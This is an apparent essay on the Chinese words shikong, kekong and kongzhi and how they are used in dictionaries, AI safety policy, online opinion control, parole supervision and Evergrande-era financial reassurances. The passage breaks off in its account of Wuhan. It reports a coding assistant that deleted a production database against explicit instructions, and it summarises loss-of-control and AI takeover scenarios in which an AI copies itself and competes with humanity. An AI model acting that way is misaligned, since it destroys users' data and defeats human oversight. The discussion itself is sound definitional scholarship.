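# The ordinary meanings of shikong and kongzhi in Chinese political, engineering and AI writing

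## What do shikong, kekong and kongzhi mean?

Shikong (失控, literally "lose control"), kekong (可控, "can control") and kongzhi (控制, "control") are ordinary Chinese words that share the character kong (控). Officials and engineers in China use them to discuss rumours, debts, crowds, batteries and supply chains, and Chinese writers on artificial intelligence use them too.

Shikong can describe both a skidding lorry and AI that escapes human control. The online dictionary iCIBA's entry *失控* gives the example 卡车失控打滑 (kache shikong dahua, "the lorry goes out of control and skids"). China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, refers to 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险 (weixie renlei shengcun fazhan de shikong fengxian, "shikong risks that threaten human survival and development"). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025),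 a bilingual publication of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, quotes this phrase.

The lorry is out of control in the ordinary sense, meaning a bounded failure, disorder or lapse of supervision. The AI phrase has the catastrophic sense, in which AI escapes human control with very grave or irreversible harm. Shikong is the same word in both, and the difference in scale comes entirely from the words around it, "skids" in the first and "threaten human survival" in the second. Translation can hide that the word is the same. The Tsinghua glossary's own English version translates 失控风险 as "uncontrolled risks" in one sentence and "risk of loss of control" in another.

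### The dictionary senses

Chinese speakers understand shikong as the opposite of kongzhi, so kongzhi comes first. HanBook's *控制*, an entry in a learners' dictionary, gives two senses. One is to control, command or dominate, and its examples are a person's temper, a horse and a government's issue of money. The other is to get something under one's hold, management or influence, as a colonial power holds a colony's economy or troops hold a hill. Jyut Dictionary, which covers Cantonese, also defines it as limiting, restraining or managing a thing so that it cannot move about freely. Its first example is 控制疫情 (kongzhi yiqing), to contain an outbreak, where kongzhi means keeping the outbreak within bounds rather than steering it.

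The general definition in the Tsinghua glossary combines these meanings. To control a thing is to steer, dominate and hold it "so that it does not go beyond its range" (使不超出范围), a definition the glossary's English text credits to the *Modern Chinese Dictionary*. The glossary adds a more technical requirement from a 2024 work on command and control technology. Whoever controls a thing must be able to assess it clearly and accurately, and must correct the process as it runs. This demands more than holding terrain, and is close to what an engineer means by feedback.

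Shikong is what happens when any of this fails. Chinese Notes gives *失控 shīkòng* a single gloss, the verb "to go out of control". iCIBA's longer list includes "runaway", "uncontrollable" and "lose control of", and its example sentences apply the word to a rocket that tumbles down soon after launch, a province torn by ethnic strife, a man with a bad temper and a crowd close to hysteria. In another example, the English sentence describes a chain of house purchases as "gummed up", or stuck, but the Chinese translation uses 失控. The translator may simply have been careless, but the word is broad enough to be used loosely for a process that has stopped working as it should.

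Jyut Dictionary's *可控* defines kekong as "to be able to control; to be controllable", so the word can describe either the person who is able to control something or the thing that can be controlled. Calling something kekong is a judgement about what someone could do rather than a report of an event, so a fire can be kekong while it is still burning.

In policy writing, kekong often appears with other adjectives, as in "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), another phrase that the glossary takes from the Framework. Party and government documents in China reuse fixed phrases. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) opens with formulas on Xi Jinping Thought and on "development" and "security". A drafter may therefore have inherited a wording about control rather than chosen it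 for AI. The first term, anquan (安全), covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), so a translator has to pick one or write both.

Guankong (管控) is easy to confuse with kongzhi in translation because English often renders both as "control". It joins kong to guan (管), "manage". HanBook's *管控* illustrates it with social control and gun control, and another online entry, *管控 guǎnkòng*, lists it under government. Guankong requires an authority with rules, permits or inspectors, whereas kongzhi can describe a rider's control of a horse.

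Zhangkong (掌控) begins with the character for the palm of the hand and means to have something in hand. 汉典's *掌控*, an online dictionary entry, gives the example of a criminal whose whereabouts are already in the zhangkong of the police, who will arrest him within days. The police know where he is and can take him when they choose, but they are not directing his movements. The older word zhangwo (掌握), which supplies the first half of zhangkong, also combines knowing and holding. According to 漢典's *掌握*, one can zhangwo a foreign language or one's own fate.

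### The unnamed controller

iCIBA translates "He lost control of his car" as 他的汽车失控了 (ta de qiche shikong le), "his car went out of control". A second bilingual dictionary, 新东方-柯林斯雅思备考词典, has the same Chinese sentence under *control*, with a shorter word for "car". The driver is the subject of the English sentence, but in the Chinese the car is the subject and the driver appears only as a possessive. A writer can leave him out altogether, and 汽车失控了 ("the car went out of control") is still a complete sentence. The particle 了 at the end marks a change of state. A reader can't tell from the sentence who should have been in charge, whether the problem was with the steering, the brakes or the speed, or whether the driver regained control a second later.

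English can do this too, as that last translation shows. But the dictionary pairs also show Chinese translators choosing the pattern even when the English original names the person responsible. In another of iCIBA's examples, Douglas only once "permitted himself to lose control of his emotions". The Chinese version has Douglas experiencing one emotional shikong in his life and doesn't mention that he permitted it. These are translated model sentences, so they show what the grammar allows, not how often Chinese officials or engineers use the pattern.

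The subject of shikong is ordinarily the thing that goes out of control. In iCIBA's example of a bad-tempered man who "would completely lose control" (会完全失控), the man loses control of himself, not of something else. So 人工智能失控 ("AI shikong") describes what AI does. 人类失控 ("humanity shikong") would be a poor way to say that people had lost control of AI, because it would suggest that people themselves were out of control.

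Two longer phrases can express that meaning. The first, 失去对…的控制 (shiqu dui … de kongzhi, "lose control of …"), has a slot for what is no longer controlled and makes it natural to name who lost control. The second, 脱离人类控制 (tuoli renlei kongzhi, "break away from human control"), is the Framework's label for its escape scenario and names humans as the controller. The first phrase conveys that meaning only when the slot is filled. Otherwise it behaves just like shikong. In iCIBA's entry for *out of control*, prices and a car with a faulty engine both "lose control" (失去控制), and the sentences mention nobody else.

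Shikong does not itself imply that the loss of control is permanent. One of iCIBA's sentences is "this shikong may never be recovered from" (这种失控可能永远无法恢复), a warning that would be redundant if the word already implied permanence. A Chinese writer who means that control is gone for good has to add words that say so.

Kekong has the same gap: "the risk is controllable" (风险可控) leaves out who could control the risk and how. The noun phrase 失控风险 can leave out more than either term, including the thing that might run away. The reader then has to work out from the surrounding text whether the writer means a model, a market or a crowd.

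### Four English equivalents

"Out of control" is the nearest English match for shikong in most contexts. It takes the same kind of subject and covers a similar range of cases. For example, iCIBA uses shikong for a forest fire that is out of control. The English phrase also has a technical use in factories, where an "out of control point" is a measurement outside its permitted limits. Instead of shikong, iCIBA translates this use as 超出管控 ("beyond guankong"). That keeps the idea of a rule without suggesting that anything is running wild.

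"Runaway" is a good translation of shikong when a process feeds or drives itself. A runaway nuclear chain reaction is 失控核链式反应 in Chinese, and the University of Hong Kong glossary entry *thermal runaway 熱失控* uses "heat shikong" for the overheating of lithium batteries. The same word is translated as "loss of control" in texts about AI, but an English reader who sees "thermal runaway" thinks of a battery fire on an aeroplane, not the end of the world.

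"Malfunction" is narrower than shikong and names a possible cause of it. In one of iCIBA's sentences, the two are separate: the car's engine had something wrong with it (有些毛病), and the car went out of control. A lorry on ice can be shikong even if every part works, while a lift that stops between floors has malfunctioned but isn't out of control. Translating shikong as "malfunction" therefore plays it down, because it shifts attention from the lack of control to a broken part.

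"Loss of control" has the opposite fault. It is a fair literal translation, and like the Chinese it can leave the controller unnamed. But it turns a common verb into a noun phrase that reads like the name of an event, and in writing on AI that phrase has a history as a technical term, which is irrelevant to the skidding lorry.

### A proposed Chinese definition for AI

The Tsinghua glossary's entry on shikong, dated 28 December 2025, addresses whether the word has acquired a technical history of its own in Chinese. Its author, Li Qiang, directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li finds no definition of shikong for AI in the Chinese literature, and writes that in general use people define control first and then call any failure to reach it shikong. But the entry also quotes a white paper on AI agents that describes "behavioural shikong", in which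 an agent leaves its preset track because of mismatched objectives, failed resource management or "evolutionary drift", with unpredictable physical consequences. Partial definitions were therefore in circulation by then, although Li found no established one.

The entry separates two dimensions of the word. In the first, a thing can no longer operate by the established rules or as people wish. In the second, humans lose their ability to operate and manage the thing. The Chinese text adds in brackets that the "things" of the first dimension include people as well as machines, while the English version refers only to "a system". The two dimensions often occur together, but either can occur alone. A program may break a rule while its operator can still shut it off, or it may do exactly what its owners want at a time when none of them could have stopped it.

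Li then proposes a definition for AI that keeps both dimensions but requires only one of them. An AI system is shikong if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively supervise and intervene in its operation.

If a translation program leaves out a paragraph of a contract, it has not operated as people intended. By the wording of the first half of the definition, this is shikong, even if the user notices at once and runs the program again. Li also borrows a scenario from the Framework as a reference point, in which an AI suddenly leaps in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. This scenario satisfies both halves. The definition covers both cases equally because it has no threshold of harm, no minimum duration and no condition that the loss be irreversible. Li may not have had anything as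 small as a missing paragraph in mind, and the word "system" could suggest a more general failure than one bad output, but nothing in the text excludes such a small error.

The entry also stretches the word by listing, under the same heading, shikong of knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, a category from the Framework. Here the AI may be working properly, but extremists obtain dangerous knowledge with its help, and the authorities, whose system of guankong no longer works, lose control of that knowledge. This is a problem of proliferation, though an English reader might expect the heading "Loss of control" to refer to a rebellious machine.

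Li, who trained as a lawyer, ends the entry with two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts. Li suggests that both tests could apply by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group. A company might then have overall control of an AI agent whose work it plans and pays for, but lack effective control over a purchase the agent made without instructions. Control would have degrees, and writers would need to specify which degree was lost for "loss of control" to mean much. The glossary does not develop this idea, and as a think tank's proposal it is not binding.

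### "Loss of control" in English

The comparison with English is misleading if we assume that "loss of control" has a fixed meaning. Apollo Research studies whether advanced AI models can deceive people and evade safety tests. Its 2025 paper, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, begins with the complaint that legislators and companies are using the term without a shared definition.

In the full study, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked at fields outside AI and found uses of "loss of control" as ordinary as those in a Chinese dictionary. For the American road safety regulator, it can mean that a car leaves the path its driver intended. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its flight path, in cybersecurity unauthorised access to personal data, and in the nuclear industry either a lost radioactive source or a chain reaction that ends in an explosion.

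Definitions of loss of control in AI also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment with contributors from many countries, limits the term to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real incident, in which a coding assistant wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident arguably fits the European definition because the users could not reliably direct the system, but it does not fit the report's because they had no trouble regaining control.

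Apollo's answer is to divide loss of control into three grades, according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure that the study adapts from an American government threshold for events of national significance.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
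- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as harm can be. The study's example is human extinction.

Deviation fits the ordinary sense of the phrase, while strict loss of control and the more serious bounded cases fit the catastrophic sense. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough. They use the same estimate of economic damage to measure both severity and persistence, so their two scales are effectively one, and it has no proper place for a failure that does little economic damage but can never be stopped.

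Apollo Research's survey helps explain why English readers associate "loss of control" with catastrophe. It drew 40 scenarios from 130 works, each meeting at least one of four current definitions, and 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The least harmful would cause about $30 billion in damage, so all 12 are well above the limit for a deviation. The definitions allow for small failures, but the failures that writers describe in detail are large. Apollo Research concludes that the main policy texts need not be read as covering every minor deviation or as covering only extinction.

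Li's definition spans all three grades. Its first half clearly covers the wiped database, and its second half, on supervision and intervention, is close to the European code. It is furthest from the International AI Safety Report because it does not address whether people can regain control.

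## What do officials mean when public opinion or a social situation is out of control?

Shikong also applies to things that nobody steers the way a driver steers a lorry, such as the mood of internet users, a crowd outside a government office or a man on parole. A Chinese sentence can still leave the controller unnamed, but in this kind of writing the reader seldom has to guess who it is. It is usually the Party or an organ of the state, which had a duty to keep watch.

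Five phrases show the pattern. Four describe a loss of control, while 可管可控 describes the condition that officials want to preserve.

| Phrase | What is, or might go, out of control | Who should hold control | Harm feared | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 舆情失控 (yuqing shikong, "public opinion out of control") | Online discussion of an incident | Local government, propaganda and internet authorities | Rumour, unrest, distrust of government | Monitor, reply early, guide, punish |
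| 可管可控 (keguan kekong, "manageable and controllable") | The internet | The Party | Loss of the official lead in public debate | Rules, licences, duties for platforms |
| 事态失控 (shitai shikong, "course of events out of control") | A particular incident | Local government and police | Injury, damage, disorder | Contain the incident, settle the dispute |
| 局面失控 (jumian shikong, "overall situation out of control") | The state of affairs in a place or country | The Party leadership | Wide or lasting disorder | Unified command, early action on risks |
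| 脱管失控 (tuoguan shikong, "slip out of supervision and control") | A person serving a sentence outside prison | The local justice authorities | A new offence | Search, notify, resume supervision |

### From an incident to an opinion crisis

Yuqing (舆情) covers more than the English "public opinion". Xu Shifu's *Online Public Opinion* (2012) defines online yuqing as the sum of a number of users' moods, feelings, views and "behavioural tendencies" (行为倾向) about an event in society. If opinion includes what people are inclined to do, officials can fear it as they would fear a crowd, even while people are still at home.

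Academic writers use several names for runaway opinion, including "opinion crisis" (舆情危机), and each writer explains some steps better than others. It usually starts with something local. In Xu's account, news breaks in one place and users then "carry" (搬运) it across the country. Xu calls online opinion a symptom of crisis in a city's public security that stays hidden until it surfaces through an event and harms residents' lives and property.

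Chang Qiyun's *The Formation and Transformation of Online Opinion in Mass Incidents* (2014) explains more precisely how opinion spreads. "Mass incident" (群体性事件, quntixing shijian) is the usual Chinese term for protests, riots and other collective disturbances. In Chang's account, users converge on one topic and a common forum forms around it. Opinion leaders then give the discussion a direction, and media outlets pick up one another's stories. Scattered sentiment becomes a public position, and if the incident also escalates, an opinion crisis follows. Chang calls the online spread a fuse, but attributes the incidents to the strains of reform and to faults in institutions.

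A slow official reply makes things worse. In *The Nature and Governance of Online Opinion* (2021), Kuang Liangfeng and Luo Yufu follow opinion on COVID-19 as it brewed, erupted, flared up again and died down. They link each stage to how local governments responded to the public's needs, and conclude that online opinion is fundamentally a problem of government response rather than of information.

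In *Hot Topics of Online Opinion and Local Government Response in China* (2018), Han Donglin and Wu Yabo used annual reports on public opinion to study government responses from 2009 to 2013. The more attention a topic drew, the more likely governments were to respond, though the type of topic also mattered. Responses prompted by attention therefore came after a topic had already become prominent. County and city governments, which are closest to incidents, were the most likely to respond, and city governments responded fastest.

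In the meantime, other people give their own accounts. Ding Boquan and Chen Xiangyu (2024) point out that internet users judge the same person or event in very different ways and choose different facts to reveal, so accounts often reverse later. They also distinguish opinion about an event (事件舆情) from opinion that has itself become an event (舆情事件). In the second case, officials have to deal with both the original event and the argument about it. The remedy Ding and Chen propose comes from Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo Standing Committee in February 2020 to track and assess opinion, speak up proactively and guide it in a positive direction. The instruction to speak up implies that otherwise the official account arrives late and has to compete with versions people already believe.

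The last step is from online opinion to offline action, and *An Evolutionary Game Model of Online Opinion on Environmental Incidents* (Zou Lin, 2024) uses the word shikong itself in describing it. In its account, herd psychology leads to 情绪失控 (qingxu shikong, "emotions out of control") and extreme language. These may set off large mass incidents in which online and offline action reinforce each other, and a serious social crisis may follow. People first lose control of themselves, like the bad-tempered man in the dictionary example, and the government then loses control of them.

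Zou's test case is the explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, on 21 March 2019, but the study is a simulation and doesn't reconstruct what people posted afterward. Its three players are online media, internet users and the government, and each keeps adjusting its strategy according to what benefits it. Zou finds that the spread of opinion depends mainly on how strongly the government rewards and punishes, and on penalties that change with the situation. Zou recommends monitoring and early warning, flexible rewards and penalties, and rules for how users express their demands, and calls all of this guankong. Zou built rewards and penalties into the model, so the finding that they matter is less striking than it looks.

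Kuang and Luo would start instead with the government's own ability to respond and the bottlenecks that slow it down. Xu faults city governments for "hard guidance" (硬引导) and for treating online opinion as something alien, and recommends "clever guidance" (巧引导) instead, but also a "firewall" against dangerous opinion. Chang wants officials to respect free expression, guide opinion at the right moment and intervene in moderation. These writers disagree about method and partly about blame, but they all address their advice to the government and expect officials to fix the trouble, even where officials caused it by failing to answer.

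This advice makes sense mainly if control can be regained. Hao Xiaoling's textbook *Online Public Opinion Analysis and Management* (2026) presents handling opinion crises as a skill students can learn, alongside data collection and sentiment analysis.

### Who keeps the internet "manageable and controllable"?

Keguan kekong (可管可控) adds keguan, "manageable", to kekong. Applied to the internet, the phrase describes a capacity the state wants to have even when there is no scandal.

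Writers often attribute the phrase to Xi's speech to propaganda officials on 19 August 2013. The speech is genuine, but the meeting was held behind closed doors and its contents became public in stages. Zhou, Feng and Hu write in *With rising confidence, Xi Jinping wields the internet as a tool* that Xi raised concerns there about the Party losing control of the national narrative online. The *People's Daily* website's report of the meeting (2013) quotes him calling ideological work "extremely important" to the Party. In September, Huang reported more of his remarks in *Xi Jinping rallies party for propaganda war on internet*, including an order to build "a strong army" and "seize the ground of new media".

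In November a document purporting to be a leaked transcript of the speech began to circulate. Davies recounts in *Destiny's Mixed Metaphors*, a chapter written in 2014, that the authorities had by then published no full text and had neither confirmed nor denied that the document was authentic. Commentators outside China trusted it because it matched what Party publications had printed about the speech in the intervening months. This is weak evidence, because a forger could have copied from those publications. For example, the transcript contains the slogan 敢抓敢管敢于亮剑, "dare to grasp, control and unsheathe the sword" in Davies's translation, which two Party newspapers had already printed on 2 September.

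It is plausible that Xi Jinping used the phrase *keguan kekong* in his speech of 19 August 2013, but the leaked transcript alone doesn't establish it. *Excerpts from Xi Jinping's Statements on the Holistic National Security Concept* (2018), a collection by the Party's institute for history and literature, includes a passage from the speech, so the Party has released at least part of the text. That passage doesn't authenticate the rest of the leaked transcript. An authorised excerpt containing the phrase would prove that Xi used it, but not that he coined it.

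Two related formulas are better documented. A Xinhua report of July 2023 lists Xi's instructions on internet work, including 党管互联网 (dang guan hulianwang, "the Party manages the internet") and 管得住是硬道理 (guandezhu shi ying daoli), roughly "being able to keep it in check is what counts". Both use guan without kong. The first names the Party as the controller, and the second calls for much the same capacity as keguan kekong. The Party also wants to use the internet, not only restrain it. In the same instructions, Xi describes using the internet well as "real skill", and in an early 2019 speech, reprinted in a Party bulletin at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, he spoke of turning it from the "greatest variable" (最大变量) into the greatest gain for the Party's cause.

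According to the *People's Daily* report of a Politburo study session in November 2025, Xi told officials at every level and in every department to strengthen their "political responsibility" for managing and governing the internet (管网治网). Officials must also guide platforms and individual publishers to fulfil their own duties. The remedies include education, administrative licensing, law enforcement and industry self-discipline, and Xi also wants officials to cut off the profits behind online disorder. In a note to its translation, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central* (2025), the Georgetown University research centre CSET interprets the speech as a sign of continuing worry about the Party's control over online discourse. CSET adds that Xi appears to see AI more as a help to that control than as a threat.

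China's internet regulator, the CAC, does much of this work. DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018) translates an essay by Zhuang Rongwen, then the CAC's new head, and summarises his aim as full Party control over online information in China. His programme included more control of new social media and more "positive energy", the official phrase for uplifting content.

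The remedies can be harsher than words such as "guide" suggest. In August 2013, as Davies recounts, the authorities arrested two venture capitalists, Charles Xue, who had more than twelve million followers on the microblogging service Weibo, and Wang Gongquan, who had 1.5 million. Televised confessions followed, and many other prominent users fell silent. In Chang's terms, the state had removed the opinion leaders, who turn scattered complaints into a shared position.

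### When a situation gets out of hand

Shitai (事态) is the course of a particular incident, and jumian (局面) is the general state of affairs. If workers at a factory gate start smashing windows, an official might speak of 事态失控 even though the rest of the city is calm. If the trouble spreads across districts and the authorities can no longer coordinate a response, 局面失控 is the better phrase. The boundary between the two terms is loose, as it is between "the incident" and "the situation" in English.

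Both phrases belong to what officials call stability work, and the typical case is again the mass incident. Hu Shengfang, in *The Internet's Role in Fuelling Mass Incidents* (2015), defines one as a crowd acting together in breach of laws or regulations, disturbing social order and endangering public safety, people and property. This is a fair list of the harms officials fear, but the definition also makes every mass incident unlawful, whatever the crowd's grievance.

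Hu compares the internet to something that feeds a fire (助燃) and looks for ways to make the material burn less easily (阻燃), including acting against online rumours through the law and rebuilding the media's sense of responsibility. Hu also wants opinion guided in a way that moves reform forward, and so returns to the grievance at the end. The fire image suits shitai because a fire can be out of control at noon and extinguished by evening, while the fire brigade's job stays the same throughout.

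Xi's statements in the national security collection show whom the Party expects to be in charge of a jumian. In October 2017 he told the new Central Committee that its members needed the ability to 驾驭政治局面 (jiayu zhengzhi jumian), to master the political situation. Jiayu is also the verb for driving a horse and cart. In a February 2015 speech, he compared the state to a game of Chinese chess in which the Party centre is the general in the command tent and the other pieces each play to their strengths. By this analogy, a jumian would be out of control when other parts of the state act without the Party centre's direction.

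The same collection has a good deal on remedies. In April 2014 Xi asked officials to prevent, manage and handle risks to national security, and to respond to and defuse challenges to social stability. In February 2017 he wanted them to look for disputes and settle them at the source. He also allowed for prevention to fail. In October 2015 he set the goal of either avoiding major risks or, when one occurred, being able to 扛得住、过得去 (kangdezhu, guodequ, "bear up and get through"). Officials are thus expected to regain control when they lose it, and an official who calls a situation kekong is claiming to have the means to do so.

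### People who drop out of supervision

Tuoguan (脱管) means slipping out of guan, and here it applies to a person serving a sentence in the community. It shares its first character with tuoli, the verb in the Framework's phrase for AI that escapes human control.

The Community Corrections Law (2019) covers four groups: people sentenced to public surveillance (管制), people with suspended sentences, parolees, and convicts temporarily allowed to serve their sentences outside prison. They must obey supervision, but they keep their lawful rights and are protected from discrimination in work, schooling and welfare. Supervision is combined with education and practical help to remove whatever might lead them to offend again. It is clear who the controller is, because the national measures for implementing the law put this work under the Party's "absolute leadership", with the justice administration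 organising it and the procuratorates checking that it is lawful.

In this setting, control largely means knowing what people are doing. Under Fujian province's detailed rules, the local justice office must "understand and grasp" (了解掌握, liaojie zhangwo) the activities and conduct of the people in its charge, and must give an opinion when one of them applies to leave the area. Zhangwo combines the senses of knowing and holding, so an office that doesn't know where a parolee is has lost control of him.

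The justice bureau in the city of Liyang, Jiangsu (2014) issued trial rules on errors by the staff who do this work. One clause applies when an offender fails to report by the deadline in the legal documents, whatever else he has done. An official who discovers this is at fault if he doesn't promptly organise a search, or doesn't tell the body that made the decision, the procuratorate and the police.

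Suppose a parolee moves to the next city without permission and works in his cousin's restaurant. He has harmed nobody, but the authorities have lost track of him, and that is enough for 脱管失控. A second parolee who robs a shop but still reports every week has done far more harm, yet he has not dropped out of supervision. The first case resembles the second half of Li Qiang's proposed definition for AI, which concerns supervision and intervention and also requires no harm.

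The loss of control is also highly recoverable. The officials find the man, deal with the breach and resume supervision, and the Liyang rules penalise staff who do not start this process.

### When the Party's own survival is at stake

Some Party texts describe irreversible losses. In the national security collection, Xi warns in October 2014 that a Party which fails to manage itself risks 亡党亡国 (wang dang wang guo), the ruin of both Party and state. In February 2015 he says that if China became "a sheet of loose sand" (一盘散沙), with everyone going their own way, the consequences would be disastrous. In December 2015 he says that a country of China's size must never make a "subversive error" on a fundamental question, because it could not retrieve or repair the situation (无法挽回、无法弥补).

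Although the August 2013 meeting was about propaganda, Xi asks in the authorised passage from his speech whether Communists can uphold the Party's leadership in an ever more complex environment at home and abroad. Less than two months earlier, he had asked whether officials would all step forward to defend the Party if a "complex situation" like a colour revolution broke out in front of them. His word for "situation" was jumian. To an official who has studied such speeches, a furious public argument about a chemical plant may look like the beginning of something much larger.

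This is an exception to the rule that officials treat loss of control as recoverable, and the December 2015 warning says plainly that the loss would be permanent. But Xi doesn't use shikong in any of these passages. He fears losing the Party's rule, and he has human causes in mind: lax discipline, officials who go their own way, hostile forces, and people who no longer believe. In the October 2014 warning, the Party is both the subject and the object of the verb guan (to manage).

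Both scales can apply to a single case. An official who fears for the regime may respond to a rumour far more harshly than its own harm would justify, while still expecting to regain control of the discussion within days.

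## What does an official claim by calling a financial or health risk controllable?

In finance and public health, other people can later check an official's claim that a situation is kekong against defaults, case counts and deaths.

China's central bankers and financial regulators say 风险可控 (fengxian kekong, "the risk is controllable") about a company or market that is already in trouble. They mean that the losses will not spread through the financial system, though people may still lose money. A longer version, 风险总体可控 (fengxian zongti kekong), adds "overall". English translators often write "generally", which can sound like "usually", but zongti means "taken as a whole", so the claim can be true even if a particular bank or developer fails.

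### The duty to prevent systemic risk

Chinese financial officials have a standing duty to prevent systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one institution spreads to others until banks can no longer lend or make payments. In Premier Li Qiang's March 2025 government work report, the phrase 牢牢守住不发生系统性风险底线 ("firmly hold the bottom line of no systemic risk") appears in the heading above the plans for property, local government debt and small local financial institutions. The heading is an instruction, and 风险可控 ("the risk is controllable") is a judgement that officials can carry it out in a particular case.

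Yi Gang's 2021 speech *G30 International Banking Seminar* named several problems in China's economy, including rising debt, difficulties at small and medium-sized banks, and possible defaults by firms that had expanded at "breakneck" speed. Yi, then governor of the People's Bank of China, the central bank, promised to watch them all "so that they do not evolve to become systemic risks". On this view, a firm may default as long as it doesn't cause banks to fail.

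Regulators also had tools for stopping the spread. Xinhua's weekly bulletin on the banking industry (2021) reported that they named 19 systemically important banks that same month. New rules required these banks to hold extra capital and draw up plans for their own recovery or winding-up.

The duty gives a regulator good reason not to call a risk 不可控 (bu kekong, "uncontrollable") in public, even when he is worried. He would be admitting failure at his main task, and might start the panic he was supposed to prevent.

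### Evergrande in October 2021

The property developer China Evergrande Group owed about $300 billion in autumn 2021, according to Yicai Global's *Debt Laden Evergrande Risks Are Controllable PBOC Yi Says*. It had missed debt payments and stopped work on some building sites, and buyers who had paid in advance did not know whether they would get their flats on time. The central bank broke its silence on Friday 15 October, according to *China's Central Bank Says Evergrande Risks Are Controllable* (2021), a Bloomberg report published by Caixin. By then investors feared that the trouble was spreading to other developers.

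Zou Lan, head of the bank's financial markets department, answered a question about Evergrande at a news briefing. Xinhua gives his conclusion as 其风险对金融行业的外溢性可控, "the spillover of its risk to the financial industry is controllable". He called the spillover (外溢性, waiyixing) controllable, not the company itself. He said Evergrande had been badly managed and had diversified blindly, and that its finances had deteriorated until the risk broke out.

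Zou based his conclusion on Evergrande's assets and debts. The company had more than 2 trillion yuan in assets, about 60% of them in development projects, which involved more than 1,000 legally separate subsidiaries. Financial debts made up less than a third of its liabilities, its creditors were dispersed, and no single financial institution had a large exposure. If each lender loses only a little, none fails and the losses don't spread.

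The argument is sound within its limits. But by the same figures, more than two-thirds of Evergrande's liabilities were not financial debt, including what it owed to suppliers and to people waiting for flats. Zou's sentence could be true even if these creditors lost a great deal.

He also described problems that had spread considerably. Banks had become wary of property companies and were all cutting back at once, so growth in loans to developers had slowed sharply. Some banks had also misunderstood a debt rule that the authorities were testing on 30 developers. Companies in its "red" tier could not increase their total interest-bearing debt, and these banks took this to mean that they could not make any new development loans. Abroad, the prices of Chinese developers' dollar bonds had fallen steeply.

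Zou called the banks' behaviour a short-term overreaction and a normal market phenomenon. Regulators had met the main banks in late September and told them to keep property lending steady. Zou cited Huarong as a precedent for the bond market. The troubles of this state-owned asset manager had pulled down the shares and bonds of similar companies, but its offshore bonds recovered quickly after it brought in strategic investors that August.

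His claims about the industry as a whole were less well supported. He said that Evergrande's problems were 个别现象 (gebie xianxiang, "an isolated phenomenon") and that the property industry was healthy overall.

Two more senior officials soon repeated the reassurance. On 17 October, Yi took a question about Evergrande at the Group of Thirty seminar. His prepared speech does not name the company, but Caixin's *Central Bank Chief Says Evergrande Risks Are Controllable* (2021) reported that he answered that he was confident the risks were controllable. China Daily (2021) quotes him as "confident that we can prevent the risk from spreading". On 20 October, Vice-Premier Liu He told a forum in Beijing that the property market had individual problems but that its risks were 总体可控 (controllable overall). He added that the market's healthy development would not change.

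English-language media translated these remarks in several ways:

- **"Controllable"** is the literal translation. Global Times' *Chinese officials say risks controllable in China's housing market amid Evergrande's debacle* (2021) has "overall controllable" for Liu's remark.
- **"Under control"** appears in China Daily's version of the same remark. It is stronger than the Chinese, because it means that somebody has already mastered the risk, while 可控 means only that somebody could.
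- **"Manageable"** is in the headline of a Reuters report on Zou's briefing, by Galbraith (2021), in *China central bank says Evergrande debt woes are manageable*, although the text below it has "controllable". The word suggests that the debts themselves are bearable, which Zou did not say.
- **"Contain"** is the verb in BNN Bloomberg's *China Says It Can Contain Economic Risks* (2021), which has Yi saying that the authorities can contain the risk. This is less literal but conveys the financial meaning best, since it names a controller and implies that the danger lies in the spread.

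The rating agency Fitch declared Evergrande in default in December 2021, a Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024, and the city's stock exchange delisted it in August 2025. Country Garden, China's largest developer by sales in 2022, defaulted on its dollar bonds in October 2023. The floor area of new buildings sold each year fell by nearly half between 2021 and 2024, according to official statistics. Liu's forecast about the market was wrong, and Li Qiang's 2025 report still put property first among the risks to defuse.

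The banks did much better. None of the 19 systemically important banks failed in those years, so Zou's narrow claim about spillover proved right, though his wider remarks about the industry did not. It's hard to say how much of this was because officials judged the risk accurately. The state owns the largest banks and can tell them to keep lending, so the officials who predicted that the damage would not spread to the banks were also able to prevent it from spreading.

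Foreign central bankers read the evidence similarly at the time, but more cautiously. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Stress in the Chinese Property Development Sector* (November 2021) describes spillovers to other parts of China's financial system as limited "so far". It also warns that stress at smaller banks was hard to observe, and that more trouble in property could slow the whole economy significantly.

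### Wuhan in January 2020

Health officials use a version of the phrase, 可防可控 (kefang kekong, "preventable and controllable"). It covers protecting people from infection and stopping an outbreak from growing.

At the end of December 2019, Hubei health officials reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, seven of them serious, in a statement relayed by Avian Flu Diary's *China* (2019). By 5 January there were 59 cases. In notices up to that date, Wuhan officials reported that investigators had found no clear evidence that the disease passed between people, and no infected medical staff, according to a briefing paper by the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat (2020).

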